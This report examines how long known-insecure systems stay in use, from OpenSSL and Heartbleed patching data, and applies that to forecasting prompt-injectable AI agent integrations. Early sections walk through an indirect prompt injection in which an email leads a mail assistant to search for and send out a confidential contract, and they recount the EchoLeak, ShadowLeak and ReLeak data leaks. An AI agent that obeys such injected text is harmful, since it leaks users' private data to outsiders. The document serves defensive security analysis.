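# How long known-insecure systems stay in use, and what that predicts for AI agents open to prompt injection

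## What is remediation lag, and what is a prompt-injectable agent integration?

Remediation lag is the time between the day a weakness in a computer system becomes publicly known and the day someone fixes, isolates or retires a given deployment of that system. A deployment is one running copy that somebody uses, and it is known-insecure if it has a publicly known weakness. Researchers have measured the lag in web servers, company networks, industrial control systems and old network protocols, where it is often months and sometimes years. AI agents connected to mail, files and databases are newer, but instructions hidden in the text they read can hijack them, and this weakness has also been public for a long time.

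Take an assistant that reads an employee's incoming mail and can also search the company's files and send messages. An outsider who wants one of those files could get it like this:

1. The outsider sends the employee an email. Among its ordinary business sentences is a request to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address.
2. The employee asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's mail.
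3. The assistant's software puts the morning's mail, hostile message included, into one block of text with the employee's request and passes the whole block to a language model.
4. The model treats the outsider's sentence as part of the job and calls for a file search.
5. The model then calls for a message to the outside address, with the contract attached.

Nobody stole a password, and the employee did nothing careless. The assistant only used permissions that it was supposed to have.

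Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, had a similar security hole, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed in *EchoLeak*. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make it collect confidential material from a user's files and messages and leak it to a server the sender controlled. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the data left in a web request that the chat window made automatically. The user did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot an ordinary work question after the email had arrived. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. Criminals have since started trying this kind of attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the email security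 company Barracuda had found phishing messages written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

### The parts of an agent integration

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues or answers the text it receives. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a file search or a send-mail command, that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, usually over several steps, to carry out a task. An agent integration is an agent connected to somebody's real data or accounts.

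Many integrations get their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published this open standard in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the application the user sees contains a small client that detects what each server offers and passes calls to it. The server may run on the user's machine or be reached over the internet.

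Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page, tool result or message, such as the hostile email above, rather than from the user.

An integration is prompt-injectable if injected text can cause a harmful action or leak that no other control stops. The second half of that definition matters a good deal. A model might follow an injected instruction every single time, and the mail assistant would still be safe from this particular theft if separate software refused to send files outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison has a popular rule of thumb for spotting the dangerous cases, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all of these. But the rule is only a rule of thumb. Poireault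 (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, who said that researchers had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. (It isn't hard to see how. An agent that can delete files can do damage without sending anything anywhere.)

### From a known weakness to a fixed deployment

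A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner would not allow. Disclosure is telling others about the vulnerability, either privately to the vendor or publicly. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one; EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. Prompt injection in general has no CVE number, because the numbers are assigned to particular flaws in particular products.

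Removing a weakness involves several separate waits. Someone has to learn of the weakness, then someone has to develop a working fix, then the vendor has to release it, and then the operator, meaning whoever runs the deployment, has to install it. Even a diligent operator has to wait for the vendor's release, and the vendor can do nothing if the operator then fails to install the fix.

EchoLeak shows the early waits. Aim's researchers found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft had partial measures in place by April and deployed a full fix in May. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Operators had no wait, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install. But someone who runs an MCP server on their own machine has to notice the new version and install it.

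Hosted assistants have had other, similar leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a hostile email made the assistant hide inbox data in a link, which the user then had to click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers ShadowLeak, in which an email could make ChatGPT's research agent, when connected to Gmail, send inbox data to an attacker's web address. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates for those three.

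| Leak | Found or reported | Fixed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, data hidden in a link | February 2024 | July 2024 | about 5 months |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 4 months |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT with Gmail) | June 2025 | early August 2025 | about 2 months |
| ReLeak (Copilot, three flaws) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | 4 to 16 weeks |

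Every delay in the table is the vendor's. Remediation lag starts when the public learns of a flaw, so it was zero for EchoLeak and ReLeak, which were fixed before then. Zero is about as good as software security gets, but it seems like the wrong answer here, because an attacker's email could make the same product leak in 2024, in 2025 and again in 2026.

The word "weakness" is ambiguous here. It can mean one particular route by which data escaped, and Microsoft closed each of those promptly. It can also mean Copilot's tendency to mistake a stranger's email for an instruction, which was there the whole time. Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in 2025 and published ReLeak, takes the second view. Faisal quotes its researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made", and reports that each ability Copilot had gained (displaying images, writing files, running code) had become another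 way for data to escape. Cato sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in that conclusion, but the series of flaws supports it.

### Bugs, settings and designs

So it matters what kind of weakness a deployment has. Some weaknesses are coding errors, where the software does something other than what the programmer intended. One patch removes a coding error for everyone who installs it. EchoLeak was partly a coding error, because Copilot's filter for removing outside links from its answers missed some of them.

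An insecure configuration, by contrast, is an unsafe setup of software that can be run safely, and the danger lasts until the operator changes a setting. Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server connected to a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use but had mistakenly left it without authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. A stranger could call the tools directly, without injecting any text or involving a language model.

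Software with an insecure design is vulnerable even when it works as its makers intended. A patch can't remove the weakness, because removing it requires redesigning the software or taking away some of its functions. Agent integrations have this problem because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim's own account of the attack, Ravia (2025) attributed it to "general design flaws" also found in other assistants, and said that to Aim's knowledge no administrator setting could have prevented it.

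A single agent integration can have all of these weaknesses at once. The mail assistant's link filter might have a bug and its file server might lack a password, while its model reads strangers' mail in the same stream as its user's requests. Fixing the bug and setting a password would make the assistant safer, but it would still be prompt-injectable.

An insecure deployment can stop being insecure in three ways. Repair removes the weakness and keeps the system doing its job. Isolation leaves the weakness in place but cuts the system off from whatever could exploit it, or from whatever it could damage. Retirement means switching the system off. For the mail assistant, isolation could mean that it no longer reads mail from outside the company, or that a person has to approve each message it sends. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options of roughly this sort,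 which restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts. They also note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. An operator who bought a mail assistant to read mail will be slow to accept that limitation.

### When the weakness became public

Preamble made the first report of prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The public learned of the problem that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text into French. The text told the model to ignore that order and output a silly phrase, and it did, even when the order warned about such tricks. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after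 SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data and a badly written program runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar remedy in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on their current architecture.

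News of prompt injection spread quickly. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained it to general technical readers on 16 September. By then, strangers were already making a recruitment company's Twitter bot post nonsense.

All of those attacks came from the person typing. The indirect form, which threatens mail assistants, dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model would later retrieve. The planted instructions worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and the researchers' own test applications. The paper also listed the danger of attacks on personal assistants that can read email, access personal data and send email. This is the example at the top of this section, and it was published more than two years before EchoLeak became public.

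February 2023 is a better date than June 2025 for when the indirect form became known. One could argue for the later date because Reddy and Gujral say that people largely considered such attacks theoretical until EchoLeak. But a weakness counts as known once someone has publicly described it, whether or not readers took it seriously, and measurements of older systems generally don't require a first victim either.

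### The question to forecast

For a single integration, the lag runs from February 2023 or from the day the integration went into use, whichever is later. Older systems mostly don't need the second date, because the server was usually already running when someone published the flaw that its operator was then late in fixing. The Model Context Protocol, however, appeared 21 months after the work of Greshake and colleagues, so the weakness was already public when any integration that uses the protocol went into use. Counting from February 2023 would make an assistant installed last week almost four years late, which makes little sense.

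The forecast measures all agent integrations from the same date, 5 December 2026. It estimates how long operators and vendors will take to repair, isolate or retire half of the integrations that are in real use and prompt-injectable on that day. It also estimates what share will still be running and prompt-injectable in the years after that.

An integration is "in real use" if it is connected to somebody's actual data or accounts, whether a vendor hosts it or the user runs it. Demonstrations do not count, which excludes a lot. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of MCP servers that were open to anyone, most were tests or demos with no apparent sensitive data. Each organisation's or person's integration counts as one deployment, so a vendor that fixed a hosted assistant would remove thousands from the count in a day. Closing one escape route, as Microsoft did in 2025, removes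 none if injected text can still do harm by another.

"Prompt-injectable" is harder to define, because some integrations resist attack quite well. For *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that a weaker model would have done worse. The assistant was also instructed not to reply to email, but it was able to, and nothing outside the model would have stopped a leak.

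Six thousand failed attempts suggest that the assistant is hard to attack, but they don't show that no email would work. The forecast includes integrations like it because the model's training is their only defence, and nobody yet knows how well that defence holds up against a patient expert. Some of the deployments in the count will therefore be much harder to attack than the word "insecure" suggests.

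## How is remediation lag measured, and what does a half-life hide?

The half-life of a group of vulnerable deployments is the time in which half of them stop being vulnerable. To measure it, researchers have to check the same deployments repeatedly and note when each one changes. They either scan the internet from outside or collect records from scanners that companies run on their own networks.

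### Scanning from outside

An Internet-wide scan sends a short message to many addresses and records which ones respond. ZMap, a free program released in 2013, made this fast. According to Durumeric's *Censys Retrospective*, it can try every IPv4 address (the older kind of internet address, of which there are about four billion) on one port in 45 minutes. A port is a numbered channel on a machine, and web servers usually use 80 or 443. Another program then contacts the machines that responded and identifies their software, often from a version number that the software sends. The researcher checks those versions against a list of known flaws, repeats the scan some weeks later, and counts the vulnerable machines that remain.

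Researchers can look up scan results on Shodan (started in 2009) or Censys (started in 2015) instead of running the scans themselves. Both are search engines that scan continuously.

These scans miss very little on popular ports. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) report in *Ten Years of ZMap* that a scan that sends one message to each address misses about 2.7% of web hosts, and that blocking hides under 5% of services from even the worst-affected scanners. But software doesn't have to use its conventional port, and only 3% of web services run on port 80. Scans of the conventional ports therefore underestimate some problems, including the exposure of industrial control systems. Censys tries all 65,000 or so ports, but a full pass takes nine months, so it also predicts where services are likely to be. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Censys* that it finds 98% of services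 on the ten most popular ports and 62% across all ports.

Private networks are a much bigger gap in scan coverage. Most offices and homes put many devices behind one public address, and *Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that this makes outside scanning useless in most cases. For the same reason, outside scans can't reach an MCP server on an employee's laptop.

Address changes also distort these measurements, because a scan identifies a machine by its internet address. If an internet provider gives a vulnerable machine a new address, the old entry disappears as if someone had fixed the machine, and a "new" vulnerable machine appears elsewhere. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) gives an example from DeadBolt, ransomware that locked network storage devices and displayed a payment address on their login pages. Only 43% of the infected internet addresses found by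 Shodan or Censys were in both datasets, compared with 79% of the payment addresses. The paper attributes the mismatch largely to the two services scanning at different times. A payment address stays on the device when its internet address changes, so many of the apparently different devices were probably the same ones.

Old entries cause the opposite error. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, who work for Censys, rechecked what the search engines listed and estimated that 92% of Censys's entries were still online, against 68% of Shodan's and 10% of ZoomEye's. A researcher who relied on ZoomEye would count many machines as vulnerable that are no longer online.

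### Records from inside

A scanner inside a company can examine laptops and internal servers that nobody can reach from outside. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), from Qualys, a security company that sells such scanners, draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record covers one flaw on one machine, starting from the day the scanner found it.

These records leave out firms that don't buy a scanner and machines that customers forgot to include. Qualys also excluded findings marked as ignored or disabled, though some of those flaws may still be there. Firms that pay to find their flaws presumably fix them faster than firms that don't, so the records probably make remediation look faster than it is overall. But Qualys sells automated patching, which gives it a commercial reason to stress how slowly firms patch.

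### The survival curve

Either kind of data can produce a survival curve. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a deployment is still vulnerable at time t. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), which studies how long known flaws last in software projects, writes it as

S(t) = 1 − F(t)

where F(t) is the probability that the weakness has gone by time t. If S(90) = 0.3 with time in days, 30% of the deployments are still vulnerable after 90 days.

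The hazard rate is the speed of repair among the deployments that are still vulnerable. In symbols it is λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S′(t) is the slope of the curve. If 50 machines are vulnerable this morning and operators fix two of them today, the hazard rate is about 4% a day. (The word comes from medicine, where the event is usually death. Here a high hazard is good news.)

If the hazard rate never changes, the curve has a simple form:

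S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, which equals 0.693/λ. Half the deployments remain after h days, a quarter after 2h and an eighth after 3h. Radioactive atoms decay like this, so their half-life determines the entire curve. We have no particular reason to expect computers to follow the same curve, because some owners are much slower than others.

### Counting the flaws that nobody has fixed yet

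Some machines are still vulnerable when a study ends, so researchers know only that repair takes longer than the study lasted. Statisticians call the records of these machines censored, as they do for machines that drop out of view partway through.

It is tempting to ignore these records and average the repairs that did happen. This makes operators look fast, because the slowest repairs haven't happened yet. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual remedy, uses each record for as long as it lasts. On every day when repairs happen, divide the number of repairs d by the number of machines n that were in view and vulnerable just before. Then multiply together the shares that were left over:

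S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all repair days up to t

Suppose a researcher follows ten vulnerable machines for 60 days. Operators fix two on day 5, two on day 14 and one on day 30. The researcher loses track of one machine on day 10 and another on day 20. The other three are still vulnerable at the end.

| Day | In view and vulnerable (n) | Fixed (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
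| 14 | 7 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

By day 14, seven machines remain in the calculation, because operators have fixed two and one has dropped out. The estimate first falls below one half on day 30, so the half-life is 30 days. The median of the five completed repairs is 14 days.

The gap can be far larger in real data. In *Time-to-Patch Metrics*, Voicu and Fouque examined an outdated environment at the software company Elastic that had no automatic patching. Of the 833 flaws on record, staff had fixed 322. The median time to fix those 322, which were the easy ones, was 5 days, but the Kaplan–Meier median, which also accounts for the unfixed flaws, was 527 days.

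The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, examined a sample of 1,000 flaw records, 250 of them still open. The closed ones took a median of 20 days to close, but about 36% of flaws were still open after three months. Nobody could calculate a true mean, because the longest record was still open and might stay open for years.

The method assumes that machines that drop out of view are about as likely to be repaired as those that stay. If neglected machines are more likely to drop out, the curve will overstate how quickly machines are repaired.

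### Why half is not enough

Censoring is a problem of incomplete data. A half-life can also mislead when the data are perfect.

Take 100 vulnerable machines. Operators will fix 60 of them, at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 days, and will never touch the other 40. The survival function is

S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^(−t/10)

Half the machines are safe when S(t) = 0.5, which requires 2^(−t/10) to fall to one sixth. This takes about 26 days. A reader who knows only this number and assumes a constant rate will expect the number of unsafe machines to keep halving every 26 days.

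| Day | Constant rate, half-life 26 days | What really remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 76 | 70 |
| 26 | 50 | 50 |
| 52 | 25 | 42 |
| 365 | 0 | 40 |

The two columns are close for the first month and then diverge widely. The curve plateaus at 40 because operators rarely or never fix what is left.

The mean repair time of about 14 days doesn't help, because it covers only the 60 machines that operators fix and leaves out the other 40.

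In this example, the hazard rate falls from 4.2% a day at the start to 1.4% on day 26 and below 0.3% by day 52. It falls because the machines nobody will fix make up a growing share of those still unfixed. Every machine that somebody will fix has the same daily chance of repair throughout, so the decline does not reflect operators losing interest.

Suppose the company then buys better patching software and fixes the 60 machines twice as fast. The half-life drops from 26 days to 13, but the other 40 machines are still vulnerable. If 55 machines were never fixed instead of 40, there would be no half-life, because the share of vulnerable machines would never fall to half.

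Real remediation curves have a similar tail. The telecommunications company Verizon reported in its 2024 study of data breaches that organisations took 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A constant rate with that half-life would leave 69% unfixed after 30 days, 10% after six months and 1% after a year. The actual shares were 85% after 30 days (relayed by Tenable, 2024), and 20% after six months and 8% after a year (Zscaler's *Key Risk-Based VM Takeaways from the 2024 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*). The constant-rate curve therefore underestimated the unfixed share at all three points, by a factor of eight after a year.

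### When the clock starts

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 March and the vendor releases a patch on 15 March. CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 1 April. A company's scanner finds it on a server on 10 April, and staff install the patch on 20 April. The remediation lag is 50 days measured from disclosure, 36 from the patch's release, 19 from the KEV listing and 10 from detection.

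All of these are legitimate measurements, but only the 50 days is the remediation lag. Counting from detection is reasonable for judging the company's staff, who can't fix a flaw they haven't found, but it leaves out any delay in finding the flaw. In Qualys's most recent year of data, 60% of flaws were still open a week after detection, and 68% a week after the KEV listing.

When the clock starts on the day CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list, some operators have already fixed it. Qualys records these repairs as day 0, so its curve starts well below 100%. Qualys also argues for starting the clock at the first attack when that comes before disclosure. For one flaw in the file compression program WinRAR, attacks began 110 days before disclosure and the average repair came 137 days after it, so Qualys puts the exposure at 247 days.

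Machines younger than the flaw need separate treatment. Voicu and Fouque describe new machines, built from an old template, that had a flaw about 100 days old on their first day in use. Their survival curves start on the day the scanner first found the flaw on each machine. The same difficulty arose with agent integrations deployed long after February 2023.

### What counts as one

Whether we count findings or companies matters as much as how we measure time. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) looked at cloud accounts at companies' suppliers that lacked multifactor authentication, a second login step besides the password. The suppliers resolved half of these findings within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. An attacker may need only one such account, so the 23% is arguably the more important number.

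Gaps like this follow from simple arithmetic. If each of a firm's 20 machines has an independent 90% chance of repair within some period, the firm has only a 12% chance of fixing them all in that time.

The unit being measured probably also explains why two medians from 2026 differ. Verizon gives a median of 43 days for full resolution of KEV flaws, while Qualys, which contributed data to Verizon's study, gives 9. Qualys measured the time to fix a single machine, and included only machines that were eventually fixed. Verizon's word "full" suggests that a flaw counts as resolved when the firm has dealt with every copy. The starting point doesn't explain the difference, because Qualys counted from detection and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes Verizon as doing the same.

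When data from many firms are pooled, a few firms with a great many machines can dominate the result. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives a half-life of 159 days for 3 billion findings at more than 500 firms, but also shows that the curves of individual firms differ enormously. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), which tested ways of alerting website owners to a problem, weighted its curves so that an owner with many sites didn't dominate the rest. The same problem is acute for hosted agent integrations.

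### When a machine disappears

The researcher lost track of two of the ten machines in the Kaplan–Meier example. Counting both as fixed would give an estimate of 30% still vulnerable at the end, and counting both as still vulnerable would give 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 43%.

How to count machines that disappear from a scan depends on what happened to them. If a machine has been retired, its lag is over. A machine that has a new address or sits behind a new firewall rule may be as vulnerable as before, although the firewall might count as isolation. These cases look identical from outside, so churn, the share of deployments in one scan that are gone in the next, doesn't measure repair. One check is how fast machines without the flaw disappear over the same period. If they disappear just as quickly, most of the disappearances among the vulnerable machines probably have nothing to do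 with security.

Scanning services also have to decide when to count a service as gone. Censys removes a service 72 hours after it first fails to answer. Durumeric and colleagues at Censys explain that keeping dead services longer makes security teams look slower than they are, while removing them too soon makes services disappear from the data and return with every brief outage.

Vulnerabilities that reappear also complicate the statistics. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* notes that its method allows only one repair per website and assumes that a repaired site stays repaired. That assumption would fit Copilot's repeated leaks poorly.

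### Cohort and stock

These curves each describe a cohort, the set of deployments that were vulnerable on one date. A cohort can grow only if repairs are undone. The stock is all deployments vulnerable now, including those added later, so it can grow even while every cohort in it shrinks.

If the operators of 100 vulnerable machines fix half of what remains each month, 50, 25 and then about 13 are left at the end of successive months. If 80 new vulnerable machines also go into use at the end of each month, the stock instead grows from 100 to 130, then 145, then about 153, and levels off near 160, even though operators are no slower than before. If operators never fix a constant share of the new machines, the stock keeps growing until arrivals stop or the old machines wear out.

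Voicu and Fouque propose tracking both the arrival rate of new flaws and a burndown rate, which measures repairs relative to arrivals. Qualys's records show why both are needed. Between the first and fourth years of its data, the share of KEV flaws still open after four weeks fell from 45% to 35%, but the number still open at that age rose sixfold.

The forecast for agent integrations follows the cohort of 5 December 2026, which excludes integrations added later. Even if operators and vendors fixed, isolated or retired half of that cohort within a year, people could be using more prompt-injectable integrations at the end of the year than at the start.

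## How quickly are flaws in ordinary servers fixed once a patch exists?

Web servers should be among the easiest systems to repair. Most run standard software, the patches are usually free, and someone is normally responsible for the machine. Researchers can also scan the servers from outside to see how long operators take to install a patch once the vendor has released it.

The best-measured cases involve OpenSSL, a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt "https" connections. A serious flaw in OpenSSL makes a large part of the web vulnerable on the same day, which makes it easier to measure how quickly servers are fixed.

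### The 2002 flaw and the Slapper worm

On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server by sending it an overlong message. They released patches within minutes, and every major free operating system had its own update within days. Any further delay was due to the servers' operators. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured that delay on 891 servers, found by searching Google for random dictionary words together with "https".

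Twice a day he sent each server a message that was one byte too long. Patched servers rejected it, while unpatched servers accepted it without harm. This is a better test than reading the version number, because some patches removed the flaw without changing the number.

Operators fixed 16% of the servers within a day and 20% or 23% within a week (the paper gives both figures). After two weeks they had still fixed less than a third, and after three weeks the repairs had almost stopped. Rescorla fitted this curve to the first month:

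V(t) = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

V(t) is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The second term represents the servers that operators were still going to fix, and it halves about every six days. The 60 is the percentage at which V(t) levels off, so if operators had continued this way, the number of vulnerable servers would never have fallen by half.

On 13 September, more than six weeks after the patch, an administrator reported that a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own) had infected his machine through this flaw. Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. News of the worm, soon named Slapper, started a second round of patching that followed the same pattern as the first. Nearly everyone who was going to act did so within three weeks, and the share of servers still vulnerable began to level off towards about a third.

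The vulnerable share fell below half during those three weeks, so the half-life was between 45 and 66 days. But that figure depends mostly on when someone released the Slapper worm. If Slapper had appeared in December, the half-life would probably have been more than four months, even with the same operators and patch.

Rescorla concluded that operators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until an attack is circulating, and those who do nothing. The last group included universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, not just the owners of forgotten machines. Waiting isn't necessarily careless, because a hasty patch can break a working server. OpenSSL's first patch gave attackers a way to crash the server. A corrected version followed ten days later, but most people who had installed the first never installed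 the second. One flaw is thin evidence that operators fall into fixed types, and Rescorla says that confirming this would take a study of many flaws.

Operators were much more likely to fix servers that ran recent versions of OpenSSL or belonged to large networks. They fixed about 70% of the servers that were running the latest version when the flaw became public, 30–40% of those a few releases behind, and none of the oldest. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in small networks were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of those belonging to Verio, a large hosting company. Alabanza, although also large, had fixed none of its servers by then, but it fixed them all once the worm appeared.

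Operators could also remove the danger without a patch. The flaw was in the code for an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, which they could turn off by changing one line in a settings file and restarting the server, with almost no effect on visitors. Only about five of the 891 servers showed clear signs of this. Rescorla's best guess is that administrators didn't know they could do it, because more than 90% of the vendors' notices left out the detail that would have told them. This is a discouraging precedent for agent integrations, where most of what an operator can do is change settings and remove abilities. But the operators in 2002 could install a patch instead, and people might pay more attention to a workaround if it were their only option.

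### Weak keys in 2008

The next case came from Debian, a free operating system that shipped its own modified copy of OpenSSL. Because of an error in that copy, the secret keys it generated came from a set of only a few hundred thousand, few enough for an attacker to list them all.

A patch stopped Debian from generating more weak keys but did not replace those already in use. Operators also had to generate a new key and obtain a new certificate, the file a web server uses to prove its identity to browsers. Yilek and colleagues scanned web servers every day to see who did this. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, compares these data with data from a later and much larger OpenSSL flaw.

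### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message that overstated its own length, and the server would reply with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable when the flaw was announced. The range is wide because nobody had scanned for it before then.

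The biggest sites reacted quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and 22 hours after the announcement only five still were. After 48 hours no site in the top 500 was vulnerable. The researchers began their own scans then, on 9 April, and found the flaw on 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million. By 4 June the figure was 3.1%.

These two numbers imply a half-life. Going from 11.5 to 3.1 takes log₂(11.5/3.1) = 1.89 halvings, and the scans were 56 days apart:

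56 / 1.89 ≈ 30 days

A month is a poor summary of how operators dealt with Heartbleed, as the same calculation for other periods shows.

| Period in 2014 | What happened | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 April | From 24–55% of top-million sites vulnerable to 11.5% | 1 to 2 days |
| 9 April to 4 June | From 11.5% to 3.1% | 30 days |
| 24 April to 1 May | Operators fixed 0.36% of the servers still vulnerable | almost 4 years |

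The last row comes from scans of the whole internet and includes only servers that had the same certificate in both scans. That leaves out operators who patched and changed certificates in the same week, so the true patching rate was probably higher. But even at ten times the measured rate, the half-life would be more than four months.

The 30-day half-life averages a very fast start and a later period with hardly any patching. Most of the decline came in the first two weeks. Within a month, operators had patched 73% of the servers that were vulnerable on 9 April. The remaining 27% of the original 11.5% is 3.1%, so the vulnerable share had probably reached its June level by early May. At a steady half-life of 30 days, operators would have fixed almost half of the remaining vulnerable servers in the last four weeks. They fixed almost none, even though the researchers had started writing to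 the owners.

The starting date also changes how bad the plateau looks. The sites that were still vulnerable in June made up 6–13% of those vulnerable on 7 April, but 27% of those vulnerable on 9 April. In two days the most attentive operators had left the group, and the operators who remained were slower on average. The forecast for agent integrations also starts late. Anyone who was going to react quickly to the news of prompt injection has had years to do so, and that cohort should therefore behave more like the group of 9 April. (The match is imperfect, because many integrations are only a few months old and their operators may not have thought about the problem yet.)

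A few companies had a large effect on the curve for the whole internet. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers dropped from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few of these companies patched their servers. Rescorla's data have similar jumps in the second week, when two hosting providers updated their servers. Hosted AI assistants should produce even bigger jumps.

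Few people think of the machines at the other extreme as servers. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including printers, office firewalls, storage devices, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. The scans don't show how much of the plateau these devices made up. They probably contributed, because the owner of a printer may not know that it contains OpenSSL.

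A fault made the scanner report 6.5–10.5% of hosts as safe when a test had merely timed out. The real shares of vulnerable hosts were therefore a little higher than the published ones, but the error affected all addresses about equally, so it can't explain the shape of the curve.

### The steps after the patch

Patching did not finish the job, because an attacker might already have copied a server's secret key. With that key an attacker can impersonate the site, whether or not the operator has since patched the server. A careful operator therefore had to do three more things:

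1. Generate a new key.
2. Get a new certificate for that key and install it.
3. Revoke the old certificate, which means having its issuer put it on a public list of certificates that browsers should reject.

Among the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched, but only 10.1% replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the same key, which made the new certificate useless as a defence, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. About 2% of the vulnerable sites therefore both replaced and revoked their certificates.

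In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues got somewhat better numbers by asking the question differently. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, they looked for servers that had ever been vulnerable, including those already patched. They could still identify patched servers because OpenSSL supported one optional feature of the encryption protocol but not another, a combination not shared by other common server software. They then checked what had happened to the servers' certificates.

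| Step | Sites vulnerable on 9 April, after a month (Durumeric and colleagues) | Certificates on any once-vulnerable server, after three weeks (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Server patched | 73% | about 90% |
| Certificate replaced | 10% | 27% |
| Old certificate revoked | about 2%, counting only sites that also replaced it | under 13% |

The steps come in the same order in both columns, with a large drop after the patch, even though the second group should look better because it includes operators who did everything in the first 48 hours.

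The extra work wasn't technically difficult. Operators had to request a new certificate from the issuer, and sometimes pay. StartCom, which gave certificates away, charged for revoking them and was criticized for continuing to do so after Heartbleed. CloudFlare, which delivers websites on behalf of their owners, revoked all its customers' certificates and estimated the cost of the extra internet traffic at about $400,000 a month. Zhang and colleagues found that issuers had updated more than 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day, so slow lists don't explain the delay. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that they depended on people coming to work and deciding to act.

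Durumeric and colleagues compared how operators responded to Heartbleed and to the weak Debian keys. They treated all servers with the same certificate as one operator's, and measured both responses from about nine days after disclosure. Operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had replaced the weak Debian keys, but they were slower to replace their certificates after Heartbleed. The weak Debian keys were certainly unsafe, whereas a key exposed to Heartbleed was unsafe only if somebody had stolen it, and an ordinary operator had no way to check for theft. The researchers suspect that many operators thought the risk was too uncertain to justify replacing their certificates.

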